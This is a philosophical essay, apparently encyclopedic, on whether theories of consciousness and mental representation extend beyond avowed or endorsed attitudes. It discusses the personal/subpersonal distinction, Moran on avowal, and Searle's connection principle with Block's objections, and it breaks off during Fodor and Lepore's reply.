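# Do theories of consciousness and mental representation cover more than what a thinker endorses?

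## The question and the distinctions it needs

Theories of mental representation are attempts to explain what it is for a mental state to be about something, and theories of consciousness are attempts to explain what it is for a state to be experienced. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much of the mind these theories cover. People can state and defend some of their attitudes, such as the belief that the rent is too high or that lying is wrong, but much of what psychologists study in them never becomes something they can state and defend.

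Here are four examples. A manager sincerely says that men and women are equally suited to a post, yet she reads the women's applications less patiently and scores them lower. An English speaker ends "cats" with an s sound and "dogs" with a z sound, and does the same with words he has never heard, but cannot say what rule he follows. A woman's visual system uses the slight difference between the images in her two eyes, the retinal disparity, to estimate how far away things are. She sees the depth but is unaware of the disparity. An experimenter flashes a block of letters for a fraction of a second, and the viewer says he saw them all, but one of them fades before he can name it.

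The question of whether all of this belongs to "the mind" combines three questions that are better asked separately. The first is which states have functional roles of the kind psychology describes, where a state's functional role is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The second is which states are phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. The third is which states are mental representations, and in what format they represent. A mental representation is an internal state with content, so it can be correct or incorrect about something, as the belief that it is raining is incorrect on a dry day. Its format is how the vehicle that carries the content is built. A sentence and a map can both carry the information that the station lies north of the river, but the map must also place the station relative to everything else on the map, while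 the sentence can leave that out.

The three answers may differ. One can coherently hold that functional roles extend down to the retina, that representation starts somewhere above it, and that only a small share of representations are conscious.

### Avowal, endorsement and two kinds of consciousness

An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of one's own attitude, made without inferring the attitude from evidence about oneself. "I think it's going to rain" is usually an avowal. If a man notices how often he ignores his brother's calls, concludes that he must resent him, and says so, his statement is sincere and may well be true, but it is not an avowal because he inferred the resentment from his own behavior. Reflective endorsement is standing by an attitude after considering whether it is right. Avowal and endorsement can each occur without the other, since a smoker can avow a craving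 he would rather not have, and a woman can stand by convictions she has never stated.

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block defines phenomenal consciousness as experience, or what it is like to feel pain, to see, to hear, to smell. Elsewhere he contrasts it with access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the control of action and for report. Whether the two definitions pick out different sets of states is a further question. In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall cites Peter Carruthers's view as one functional account among several. Carruthers identifies conscious states with "globally broadcast" ones, those whose contents go out to many consumer systems at once. If Carruthers is right, every experienced state is also accessible.

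Ordinary experiences, by contrast, can be conscious without being endorsed. A toothache is a clear case of phenomenal consciousness, but there is nothing in it to endorse. The person who has it can endorse the belief that her tooth needs treatment, but she cannot stand by the ache itself or take it back. Some philosophers hold that pains represent damage to the body, but even so, the ache does not stop when she becomes convinced that there is no damage. An unwelcome impulse is slightly different, because a person can avow it without endorsing it. A father walking a screaming baby at four in the morning may feel an urge to shout, know exactly what he feels, and reject the urge.

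Stored beliefs are the opposite case. Most adults believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are cooking or asleep and not thinking of Paris, and they would stand by that belief if asked. A few philosophers reject this example. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, mentions Galen Strawson's view that all mental states are necessarily conscious, which implies that a belief nobody is thinking of is not a mental state. Dänzer calls this an extreme minority position, and it does seem hard to accept, since such beliefs are among the standard examples of the mental.

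Phenomenal consciousness covers more than what a thinker endorses, since a theory limited to endorsed attitudes would leave out a toothache or the urge to shout. Whether it also covers more than the thinker can access is still an open question.

### The four cases compared

The table compares the four opening cases on these properties. Each row concerns the state involved in the case, not any belief the person may have about that state.

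| State | Psychological functional role | Phenomenally conscious | Access conscious | Represents | Avowed or endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's biased reaction | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No; she avows the opposite |
| The speaker's rule for s and z | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No |
| The visual system's measure of disparity | Yes | Not for the person; disputed for the subsystem | No | Disputed | No |
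| The letter nobody could name | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes; how much detail is disputed | No |

Psychologists would trace the manager's reaction to an implicit attitude, an evaluation that they infer from fast or indirect responses and that the person may not endorse. The problem of the conflicted believer is whether this attitude is a belief, a mere association or something in between. The entry under "represents" depends on the answer. The two entries on consciousness also depend on it in part, because she might feel an evaluation as a faint unease that she could report if she attended to it.

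With the rule of pronunciation, it is unclear whether the speaker has an internal state with the rule as its content or only a mechanism whose output conforms to the rule. Nobody thinks he experiences the rule. He might learn it in a linguistics course and state it correctly, but he would then be reporting something he had learned about speakers of English, himself included. He still could not avow the state that had shaped his speech since childhood.

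A thinker can therefore believe something while a part of the same mind uses the same content separately. In Westfall's example from vision, a bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below can produce the same pattern on the retina, and the visual system resolves the ambiguity by "assuming" that light comes from overhead. Westfall also believes that light usually comes from overhead, but that belief plays no part in resolving the ambiguity, and in known illusions the visual system interprets the scene in a way that conflicts with what the viewer believes. A state's content alone therefore doesn't determine whether the state is the thinker's own attitude.

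The disparity row has a split entry because a few theorists take seriously the idea that parts of a brain might have experiences. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, denies this, holding that consciousness, like thought and action, appears only in explanations of whole persons. Block uses brief displays like the one with the letter to argue that people can experience more than they can access, and his critics reply that the viewer experiences less than he supposes.

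### Dennett's two levels of explanation

Philosophers call the contrast between what a person does and what her visual system does the personal/sub-personal distinction. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett separated a personal level of explanation, which deals with people, their sensations and their activities, from a "sub-personal" level, which deals with brains and events in the nervous system. Dennett used the example of pain in the central passage, which Hornsby quotes in *Personal and sub-personal* (2000). He argued that once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows which part of her hurts and that this made her react as she did, we have said everything that the personal vocabulary allows. Any further explanation has to describe nerves and brain events, and Dennett thought that someone who gives it is no longer talking about pains. Hornsby traces the idea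 to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both believed that some questions about persons cannot be answered better by describing the machinery inside them.

As cognitive scientists now usually use the terms, a personal-level explanation ascribes psychological states to the whole person, and a subpersonal one ascribes them to the person's parts or subsystems. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, explains the difference with the example of a broken window. We can explain why the window broke when it did by citing an earlier event, someone throwing a stone, or explain why glass shatters the way it does by citing its molecular structure. Drayson calls explanation by earlier events horizontal and explanation by components vertical. "She braked because she saw that the lorry was close" is horizontal and personal. An explanation of how she can see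 distance at all, which cites subsystems that compare images and pass on the result, is vertical and subpersonal, though it still uses psychological words.

Around 1960, psychologists such as J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave began to break a person's capacities down into simpler ones and assign these to subsystems. Critics charged them with two fallacies. The mereological fallacy is applying to a part a description that fits only the whole, such as calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. The homunculus fallacy is explaining an intelligent agent by putting another intelligent agent inside it, which in turn needs explaining. Dennett replied to the first charge that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing and deciding to justify stretching those words to cover them. To the second, he replied that a regress arises only if the inner agent is as clever as the outer one. If a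 team of less clever agents does the work, and each of these consists of still less clever ones, the analysis eventually reaches components simple enough for mechanical or biological laws to explain.

Drayson says Dennett introduced the distinction to defend such explanations. Dänzer disagrees, pointing out that in 1969 Dennett refused to ascribe beliefs and inferences to subsystems, allowing only that states and events in the nervous system could have content, and that he had accepted the little agents by 1978. The correction matters to the question about representation because it separates two easily confused claims. One can hold that a neural event in the visual system represents a certain disparity without holding that anything in that system believes or concludes that the disparity is that large.

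Hornsby, John McDowell and others, whom Drayson groups together as the "Pittsburgh school", read Dennett's distinction between personal and subpersonal explanations as more than a contrast between whole and part. Hornsby points out that kinetic theory explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules, yet the gas is as impersonal as the molecules. On the school's view, personal explanations make an action intelligible by showing that the agent had reason to do it, which no account of internal machinery could do. These theorists take subpersonal explanations to be physiological, not psychological. If they are right, the "yes" entries in the table for the rule of pronunciation and for disparity are wrong, because those states would have causes and effects but no psychological role.

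Drayson (2014), in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, objects that this goes well beyond the distinction, which leaves open how the two sorts of explanation relate. She also notes that the school restricts the personal level to explanation by reasons, although Dennett's first example was pain. A recent conference abstract, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), finds support in Dennett's book for more than one view of the relation. He is an autonomist about pain, meaning that he holds that personal explanation stands on its own. He is not an autonomist about reasons, since he writes that a reason is my real reason because one of the information-processing events that cause my action has it as its content. He also proposes replacing the everyday word "awareness" with two technical terms, one for awareness that a person can report through a subpersonal language system and one for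 awareness without that link. The abstract concludes that autonomists and their opponents give rival answers to a single question, whereas Drayson (2012) had argued that they do not share a distinction.

The textual case looks sound to that extent, and it fits well with a remedy Dänzer offers. He separates "thick" versions of the distinction, which assume a contested theory of mind, from a "thin" version that all sides could accept. The thin version applies first to statements. A statement belongs to the personal level if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and to the subpersonal level if it is transparently about her parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that the subject matter is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the relevant concept. For example, some functionalists, who think that functional role makes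 a state the mental state it is, hold that "Paul believes that snow is white" is equivalent to "Paul has an internal state, with the content that snow is white, which plays the role of a belief". They may be right, but the equivalence isn't obvious, so the first sentence is personal-level and the second is subpersonal whichever theory is true.

Dänzer's version also handles cases that are difficult for the horizontal and vertical scheme. For example, Paul can pick out flying mammals because he knows what bats look like and knows that no other mammals fly. This explanation is clearly personal, although it need not cite any earlier event. Conversely, some theories of language describe sequences of processes inside the systems that interpret speech. These sequences are horizontal but clearly subpersonal. A drawback of Dänzer's version is that it classifies "Paul has a tear in his calf muscle"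 and purely neural descriptions as subpersonal. Dänzer accepts this for the sake of neutrality, and one can write "subpersonal psychology" to refer to the narrower category.

### Why "subpersonal state" is ambiguous

Dänzer and Drayson agree that Dennett's distinction sorts explanations and does not by itself sort states. Suppose Jerry Fodor was right that believing something consists in standing in a computational relation to an internal representation of it. Then an everyday explanation that mentions the belief and a computational explanation that mentions the representation describe the same state of affairs, and "subpersonal" does not name a separate set of states. Helen Steward, by contrast, thinks that everyday talk of beliefs does not commit us to concrete inner states, and John Bickle treats subpersonal psychology as a device for finding the right place in the brain, to be discarded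 once neuroscientists have found it. Inferring two kinds of state from two kinds of explanation therefore requires a theory of what the explanations refer to.

On Fodor's kind of theory, every belief has a counterpart among the states that subpersonal psychology posits, but many of those states, such as the speaker's rule and the measure of disparity, have no counterpart in everyday psychology. Stephen Stich named such states "subdoxastic" in 1978. They have content and help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of Stich's criteria for telling the two apart is inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any of a thinker's other beliefs to yield new ones, whereas subdoxastic states lack this capacity.

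Many philosophers have since replaced Stich's word with "subpersonal", so "subpersonal state" now has more than one meaning. It can mean any state that subpersonal psychology posits, including those that are beliefs. Martin Davies uses it in this broad way when he says that physical configurations underlie conscious thoughts, share their contents, and belong to types that figure in subpersonal psychology. It can also mean only those that are not beliefs. Fodor used the word in this narrower way in 1987, for operations that correspond to nothing that people, as opposed to their nervous systems, ever do. For members of the Pittsburgh school, subpersonal states are bodily states and not psychological ones.

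Drayson (2014) uses an argument by José Bermúdez to show the harm in confusing the broad and narrow senses of "subpersonal". Bermúdez says that Fodor's theory is a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, which is true in the broad sense. He adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism, which is true in the narrow sense. He concludes that Fodor's theory cannot explain how people evaluate their own thoughts. But the conclusion does not follow, because on Fodor's theory beliefs are subpersonal in the broad sense, and nothing cuts them off from evaluation.

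Inferring "unconscious" from "subpersonal" risks the same mistake. A subpersonal explanation can posit conscious states. As Drayson (2012) observes, a Freudian explanation may cite an unconscious wish and still be personal, because it explains what somebody did by what she wanted. Reserving "personal" and "subpersonal" for explanations, and using "subdoxastic" for the states that have no everyday counterpart, is safer.

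Westfall still wants to distinguish personal from subpersonal states, but he recognises that this is hard to do. Persons have pains, perceptions, beliefs, moods, skills and character traits. Consciousness cannot be what unites these, because a trait such as extroversion need not be conscious. A shared functional role cannot unite them either, because their roles differ, and listing those roles would not explain why these states belong to the person and others do not. Westfall proposes that a state is personal when it belongs to a kind that everyday psychology recognises. On his account, calling the speaker's rule subpersonal means that everyday psychology has no category for it, which leaves open whether the rule has content. Rupert, by contrast, argues in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* that scientists should choose their models by normal scientific standards, without regard to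 facts about a supposed personal level.

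## The case for starting from what a thinker avows

Rupert advised building models of the mind without worrying about a personal level. Other philosophers start instead with a thinker who has reasons for what she believes and can defend it when challenged. They regard beliefs, desires and intentions as belonging to her standpoint, and they doubt that a state of her visual system could be the same sort of thing. Their case bears mainly on representation, because it concerns which states literally have content. It bears less on functional role and has little to do with phenomenal consciousness.

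McDowell and Hornsby argue from the kind of explanation in which attitudes appear. Richard Moran argues from the way people know their own minds, and only his argument makes avowal central.

### Explaining people by their reasons

Suppose a woman boards a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. This explanation cites something that happened before she got on, and it also shows that boarding was sensible, given what she believed and where she wanted to go. In a passage that Drayson quotes, McDowell says that attitude concepts have their "proper home" in explanations of this sort, which make things intelligible by showing that they are, or nearly are, as they rationally ought to be. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, sets out the contrast that McDowell has in mind. We explain why a kettle boils by showing that heated water generally behaves this way, without showing that boiling was rational.

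As Macdonald presents McDowell's view, a creature can answer to reasons only if it can reflect on them critically, by weighing its evidence, checking whether its beliefs fit together and thinking about what would follow from its actions. Otherwise its reasons merely cause what it thinks and does, and justify nothing. McDowell thinks that this kind of reflection requires concepts, and that having concepts requires language. If the driver announces that the bus will end its route early at Waterloo, the woman can recognize that she has lost her reason for staying on it, but on his view no part of her brain can recognize this.

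If attitudes belong to reason-giving explanations, and only whole persons answer to reasons, then only whole persons have attitudes. A psychologist who says that the visual system "assumes" that light comes from above must then be speaking figuratively or describing something other than an assumption. Reason-giving explanation is also autonomous, meaning that no discovery about the brain could explain the same things again.

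Hornsby supports the autonomy of such explanations with an argument about action. Descartes thought that the soul moves the hand by moving a gland in the brain, which drives "spirits" through the nerves into the muscles. Hornsby argues that the soul cannot be trying to move the gland, since people can move their hands without knowing anything about glands. If it is trying to move the hand, it must either act on something at a distance or know how to reach the hand through the gland, which it doesn't. She thinks a physical event in the brain would face the same difficulty, because a small piece of brain is also some way from the hand and doesn't know how to reach it. So she doesn't blame the difficulty on the soul's being immaterial, as philosophers usually do. The difficulty disappears once we say that the person moves her hand. If someone asks how she does it, the answer is that she just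 can. What in her nerves and muscles gives her this ability is a separate question, which scientists can investigate.

An opponent could answer that nobody thinks a piece of brain moves a hand in the way a person does. A brain event might make the hand rise as a spark sets off an explosion, without any aim or know-how. Hornsby expects this answer, and uses the comparison with Descartes to point out that such accounts include nothing with the powers of an agent. That seems right about agents, but it is less clear what it shows about content. A description of the brain that leaves out agents might still include a state that registers how far away the bus is.

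Macdonald objects to the contrast between rational norms and natural laws because biology doesn't fit neatly on either side. Biologists who explain organs by their functions use a standard that an organ can fail to meet. A heart that pumps badly, for example, is failing to do what hearts are for. Macdonald starts from an account on which a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that helped their bearers reproduce. Two physically identical structures could therefore have different functions if their histories differed. Philosophers called teleosemanticists use such functions to explain what mental states are about. If they are right, a mental state could have a standard of correctness even if nobody had ever reflected on it.

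Macdonald expects McDowell to reply that this is the wrong sort of norm, because a heart that fails has not misjudged any evidence. That is a fair reply about belief, but representation may require less than belief does. It isn't obvious that a state can be correct or incorrect only if it belongs to a thinker who can tell good reasons from bad. McDowell also likens learning to respond to reasons to the bodily changes of puberty, since both are part of normal human maturation. Macdonald asks why natural science should then be able to explain how other animals mature but not this part of human maturation.

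### What the frog learns and what its eye does

McDowell applied his view to perception in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), an essay in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). His main example is the frog, which is useful because frogs don't avow anything.

A frog's visual system reacts to any small moving speck. McDowell concludes that we should not say the frog learns by sight where the bugs are, as we might suppose from watching it catch flies. It learns at most that there is something bug-like in a certain place. Facts about the frog's parts therefore constrain what we can say about the whole animal, but McDowell still distinguishes the two kinds of description. He holds that the frog literally learns things about its surroundings, whereas talk of the eye informing the part of the frog that controls its movements is "irreducibly metaphorical".

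McDowell's reason is that a mechanism inside the frog responds only to the structure of the signals that reach it, which mean nothing to it. In Dennett's terms, the mechanism is a syntactic engine, which works on signals according to their form, whereas the animal is a semantic engine, which finds out about things. We describe the mechanism as if it were interpreting evidence because nobody knows how else to connect it with the competence of the whole animal. McDowell doesn't want scientists to stop talking this way, because he thinks it helps explain what enables a frog to see, though not what its seeing consists in. If we tried to build real content out of content that is only "as if", he argues, real content would become fragile too. He applies the same distinction to Dennett's proposal that people are conscious because information flows through them in a certain pattern. He accepts that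 this may make consciousness possible but denies that consciousness consists in it.

McDowell's argument depends on the premise that a state has content only if it means something to the system it belongs to. One could object that the signal for retinal disparity might be about distance if the animal steers by it, even though the signal means nothing to the cells that carry it. McDowell would say that the animal is then dealing with distance, not the signal. The two sides agree about what the signal does but disagree about whether that counts as representing.

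Hornsby is more permissive than McDowell. She compares attitudes in subsystems with those we might jokingly ascribe to a word processor, which behaves as if it believed that its user wanted a capital letter after every full stop. But she allows scientists to posit states with representational content, provided they don't assume that it is the kind of content persons' states have. She could therefore accept that the visual system represents disparity, which McDowell could accept only as a metaphor. She also describes subpersonal psychology as a science with plenty of tasks of its own, which is hard to reconcile with Drayson's claim that the whole Pittsburgh school treats subpersonal explanation as physiology.

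Hornsby thinks that scientists lose nothing by accepting her view and may gain some freedom. People's thoughts have a systematic structure, and some philosophers infer that the brain must contain sentence-like symbols with a matching structure. Others hope to model cognition with connectionist networks, in which many simple units influence one another without needing such symbols. A few of them have worried that the networks' success would show that nobody has beliefs. But if explanations of the brain don't have to repeat the steps of a person's reasoning, the networks could succeed and people could still have beliefs. The format of the brain's representations would then have to be discovered empirically, not by reflecting on how people think.

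The frog example also shows that McDowell limits representation to whole animals, not to what a thinker can endorse. In another passage that Macdonald quotes, McDowell says that animals can have knowledge and that a cat is genuinely aware of its prey. He thinks that answering to reasons requires reflection but learning about the world does not. His view therefore doesn't support limiting representation to what a thinker can avow.

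### Bennett and Hacker's objection

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker are stricter than McDowell in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). McDowell approves of "as if" talk about the brain, but they think that most neuroscientists who say the brain believes or decides mean it literally and are misusing words. They build on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. We say that a toddler sees a ball because she reaches for it, follows it with her eyes and looks for it when it rolls under the sofa. Her visual cortex does none of this. For Bennett and Hacker, calling the cortex blind makes no more sense than calling it sighted. If so, no experiment could show that the cortex sees, and anyone who says it does commits the mereological fallacy.

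Dennett presented the likeness between brain processes and guessing or deciding as a surprising empirical discovery. His case for extending those words to brain processes is stronger because wholes and parts often share properties. Both halves of a wet sponge are wet, and a heavy wall can be made of heavy stones. A critic who objects that the cortex is only part of the toddler must therefore also show that a part cannot guess or decide.

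Bennett and Hacker try to do that by pointing to the behaviour that guides our use of words like "see". However, scientists often give an old word a new use, as physicists did with "work" and "charge", and then judge the new use by what it helps them explain. The objection is still useful as a warning. If a researcher says that the hippocampus "remembers" a route, it doesn't follow that the hippocampus has feelings or beliefs about the route. She has to say which of the word's usual implications she intends to keep.

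Dennett answered the homunculus objection by arguing that the regress ends if each layer of inner agents is less clever than the one it explains. Suppose a driver judges how far away a lorry is. One subsystem matches points in the images from her two eyes, and another finds how far apart the matched points lie by subtraction. A simple circuit can subtract, so nothing inside her head has to look at the lorry.

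Hornsby doubts the phrase "less clever" because subsystems of the visual system do in microseconds what would take an unaided person years. This is a good point about speed and computing power, but ending the regress doesn't depend on either. It requires the unexplained share of the driver's intelligence to shrink from layer to layer, and a circuit that subtracts very quickly understands no more about lorries than a slow one.

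Hornsby has a more serious complaint about the position Dennett later took in defending such explanations. He recommends taking the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent whenever this helps to predict what it will do. We can take this stance towards people, their subsystems, chess computers and even thermostats. Hornsby objects that "belief" then has the same sense in all these cases, so that a person differs from a thermostat only in degree. But someone can defend content in subsystems without accepting this view of belief. They can say that states of the visual system literally represent distances, but that only the driver believes anything about the lorry. On Dänzer's reading, Dennett's position in 1969 was close to this.

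The mereological objection has no bearing on avowal. If it succeeded, it would count against ascribing a rule of pronunciation to part of the English speaker's brain, or a measure of disparity to part of the visual system. We could still say that the manager is impatient with the women's applications, because that ascribes impatience to the whole person.

### Moran on making up one's mind

People usually know what they believe without observing their own behaviour, and others trust their word on it more than an outsider's. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) summarises his argument about avowal, which attempts to explain both facts together.

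If you ask a woman whether she believes it will rain, she will probably look at the sky. Moran calls the question "Do I believe that p?" transparent to the question "Is p true?" when a person answers the first by considering the reasons that bear on the second. This can seem puzzling, since the weather and her state of mind are different subjects. On Moran's account, she answers by making up her mind. When she concludes from the clouds that it will rain, she thereby comes to believe it, so she doesn't also have to check whether she does.

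Moran calls a question deliberative if one answers it by making a decision or commitment, and theoretical if one answers it by discovering a state of mind that was already there. "What am I going to do now?" is usually deliberative. "What was I about to do?", asked by a man who has just walked into the kitchen, is theoretical. Moran reserves "avowal" for transparent answers, so a sincere statement made without inference may not be an avowal. A smoker may know at once that he craves a cigarette, but if he sees no reason to smoke, he has not avowed the craving in Moran's sense.

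People can fail to meet this condition. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) points out that a rational person knows her beliefs may be false, so that her believing something and its being true are different facts. There can also be practical reasons for having a belief. A patient might do better if she believed she would recover, but that is no evidence that she will. Moran holds that believing something commits a person to its truth, and that this is why she ought to be able to answer whether she believes it by looking at the world. The sentence "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't", one form of Moore's paradox, could easily be true of someone, but a speaker who asserted it would be ascribing a belief to herself while refusing to endorse it.

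Suppose a woman notices that she counts her change whenever her sister has been to the shop for her, and that she moves her purse when her sister visits. She concludes that she must believe her sister is dishonest. Yet when she considers whether her sister is dishonest, everything she can think of suggests otherwise. She knows about her belief only as she might know about a friend's, and in Moran's terms she is alienated from it. She could try to get rid of the belief by leaving her purse out and seeing whether she relaxes. Moran doesn't object to such methods, which he compares to aids for quitting smoking. But she would be managing herself as she might manage someone else, and she would have to wait for the results before she could say what she believed.

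### Why an alienated belief is still a belief

The woman's alienated belief has the functional role of a belief, since together with her knowledge that her sister has a key, it might lead her to lock a drawer. It also has content, because if the sister has been taking money, the belief is true and the woman's considered opinion is false. Moran's account does not support the view that considered endorsement settles what a person believes, which would imply that she lacks this belief. Calling her alienated from the belief implies that it is hers, since she could hardly be alienated from someone else's. The account also requires a state for her to discover when she asks the theoretical question.

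Moran, the leading defender of transparency, explicitly counts more as belief than what people have considered, and he allows that beliefs may take more than one representational format. He thinks we have every reason to say that someone believes his car is not edible, even if the thought has never crossed his mind. He also includes repressed beliefs and the beliefs that guide a skilled performance. A person's beliefs about the way home may guide him perfectly well even if he has trouble putting them into words, and Moran suggests that they may be more like a map than a sentence.

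Komarine Romdenh-Romluc argues that such beliefs cannot also be states of a subsystem, because therapy can restore a person's authority over a suppressed belief, and the parts of an information-processing system are not the kind of thing anyone can have authority over. In his reply, Moran agrees with her that no single account will fit every unconscious belief. But Romdenh-Romluc's argument seems to have the same problem as Bermúdez's. If Fodor is right, a woman's conscious belief that it will rain is also a state of an information-processing system, and she has authority over that belief. A state would be beyond her authority because it was isolated from her reasoning. Therapy might end that isolation for a suppressed belief, but the measure of disparity will presumably always be isolated.

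Transparency works best for belief. David Finkelstein has objected that it doesn't explain how people know their attitudes and emotions more generally. Moran concedes that his account applies to less cognitive attitudes only with more or less strain, and that people have no first-person authority over some of them. Moran also uses "reason" more broadly than McDowell does. He says a dancer following the music is using her reason because there is something she is trying to get right. If that is enough, much of what people do without reflecting can be a response to reasons, though Moran is still talking about the dancer and not about a part of her brain.

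### What the view denies

McDowell, Hornsby and Moran do not make the very strong claim that states nobody endorses do not exist. McDowell thinks cognitive science may be indispensable for explaining how the frog's machinery works, Hornsby wants scientists to study our own machinery, and Moran discusses unendorsed attitudes at length.

A more moderate claim is that the states exist but are not mental. Bennett and Hacker hold something like this about whatever goes on in parts of the brain, as does McDowell, who thinks such states have no literal content. Hornsby agrees that they are not attitudes. But these arguments all concern parts of people, so they do not count against an unendorsed attitude that belongs to a whole person. John Searle also limits the mental, but by consciousness rather than endorsement.

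Moran's position is weaker still. He accepts that the woman's distrust of her sister is a mental state and that it is hers. She lacks the standing to speak for it, because thinking about her sister can't settle whether she distrusts her. His account of authority is convincing, but it doesn't bear on the functional role or content of her belief.

Responsibility is harder to account for. Moran says that someone who answers a deliberative question about his belief assumes both authority over it and responsibility for it. But the manager who scores women lower may have no more authority over her reaction than a colleague who has seen the scores, and few people would excuse her for that reason. We might say that she is responsible for the reaction because it ought to depend on her judgment about the applicants, even though it currently doesn't. Nobody would say she is responsible in this way for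 the rule that makes her pronounce "dogs" with a z.

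## The view that representation depends on consciousness

McDowell limits literal content to whole animals. John Searle limits it to states that are conscious or could become conscious, whether or not anyone endorses them. On his view, the woman who distrusts her sister without admitting it to herself has a belief with content, because she could become conscious of it. Searle accepts that something in an English speaker's brain makes him end "dogs" with a z sound, but he denies that it represents a rule or anything else, because it could never become conscious.

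Philosophers say that a state has intentionality when it is about something. The term has no special connection to acting on purpose. Searle claims that intentionality, and with it representation, depends on phenomenal consciousness.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle proposed the connection principle in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and defended it again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). It holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle. "In principle" allows for obstacles, so when Searle imagines people with a blockage that always keeps their desire for water from becoming conscious, he still counts them as wanting water.

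His argument starts from the fact that people represent a thing under some aspects and not others. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but a girl who has never heard this may believe that the evening star is beautiful and have no opinion about the morning star. Searle calls the way a state represents its object the state's aspectual shape. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

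1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape, whether or not it is conscious.
2. No description of behaviour, neurons or anything else that an outsider could observe fully captures an aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but neurophysiological states and processes.
4. An unconscious state must therefore owe its aspectual shape to its relation to something else.
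5. The only relation that could supply an aspectual shape is that of being a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. So every unconscious state that is about something is a possible conscious thought or experience.

When the girl is asleep, her belief is only a condition of her brain, and Searle thinks that nothing about her neurons makes it a belief about the evening star rather than the morning star. As Kriegel (2003) explains in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, the only relevant fact for Searle is that the belief would be about the evening star if it were conscious.

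One could object that unconscious beliefs are not really about anything and that we only talk as if they were. Searle replies that we use unconscious beliefs to explain what people do, and that a merely metaphorical belief would explain nothing. The fifth step is more vulnerable. Ludwig points out that it depends on the fact that we cannot think of anything else that could supply an aspectual shape, and that we might only lack imagination. Searle conceded that the argument was not demonstrative.

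The principle allows many unconscious states to have content, including Freud's repressed wishes and a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. It would deny content to the "deep unconscious", the states that nobody could bring to consciousness even in principle. These include the principles of universal grammar, which Noam Chomsky takes all human languages to share and which may be inaccessible to introspection, and the visual system's "assumption" that light comes from above.

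Searle wants cognitive scientists, including linguists and vision scientists, to replace explanations that appeal to such states with the kind that biologists already use. When a woman turns her head, a reflex turns her eyes the other way, which keeps the image steady on her retinas. Physiologists describe the mechanism and explain that people have it because seeing steadily is an advantage. They don't need to suppose that her eyes are following a rule.

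### Block's more conscious people

Block replies with another rule of pronunciation. In some dialects of English, people pronounce a hard g in "finger" but not in "singer". He suggests that they follow a rule of dropping the g when an "-nger" word comes from a verb ending in "-ng" and pronouncing it otherwise. Suppose someone tells a speaker of such a dialect that "to bling" means to look under tables, and asks her what to call a person who blings. She says "blinger", rhyming it with "singer". She has never heard the word, so she can't be relying on a memorized list. Block admits that this is weak evidence for a represented rule, but Searle's argument would exclude the rule however good the evidence became.

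As Block reads Searle, the people with the blockage want water because they are in the brain state that makes the rest of us consciously want water. Block then imagines people who are more conscious than we are. They are aware of using the rule when they say "singer", and they are in a certain brain state whenever they use it. Ordinary speakers of the dialect are in that brain state too. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers must have a blockage that keeps them from becoming conscious of the rule, so they represent it. Since Block could tell the same story about any state that psychologists posit, the principle would no longer exclude anything.

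According to Schröder (1995), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, Searle distinguishes consciousness of an object from consciousness of a mental state. He does this to answer the objection that a deep unconscious rule would stop being deep once somebody became conscious of it. The distinction fits someone who has merely learned a rule in a linguistics course, but it doesn't fit Block's imaginary people, who are conscious of using the rule. Schröder thinks the distinction fails to meet the objection.

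Searle could also say that people do feel thirst, whereas nobody has consciously applied Block's rule in ordinary speech. But it would be strange if an English speaker's brain began to represent the rule when people who were more conscious came into existence elsewhere.

Block also asks which kind of consciousness Searle means. If he means access consciousness, two states could be alike in themselves and differ only in whether the systems for reasoning and speech could reach them. It is hard to see why that difference should decide whether a state is about anything. Searle answers that he recognizes no such sense of the word. By consciousness he means the subjective awareness that begins when someone wakes up and continues until she falls into a dreamless sleep, and he counts dreams as a weaker form of it. He says that a driver who barely attends to a familiar road is still conscious of it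 at the edge of her attention, and would crash if she were not.

That leaves phenomenal consciousness. Block asks how Searle knows that there is nothing it is like to have the rule. The speaker can't report any such experience, but this shows only that her systems for reasoning and reporting have no information about one. Many cognitive scientists divide the mind into modules that cannot access each other's states, so they cannot dismiss the possibility that one module has experiences the others have no information about. Few of them would want to defend the rule this way, but the burden of proof still seems to fall on Searle, since he is asking them to give up their theories because the states they posit are unconscious.

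### What "could be conscious" means

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), look for a version of the principle that is plausible and contentious, meaning it would conflict with what cognitive scientists believe. They think Searle has not found one.

A creature that could never be conscious of anything would plausibly have no intentional states. Cognitive scientists could accept this, because they attribute unconscious rules to people, who are conscious most of the day. They could also accept that any content of an unconscious state could be the content of a conscious one. Linguists, for example, consciously think about the rules of English, and their thoughts have the same contents as the unconscious states they posit in other speakers.

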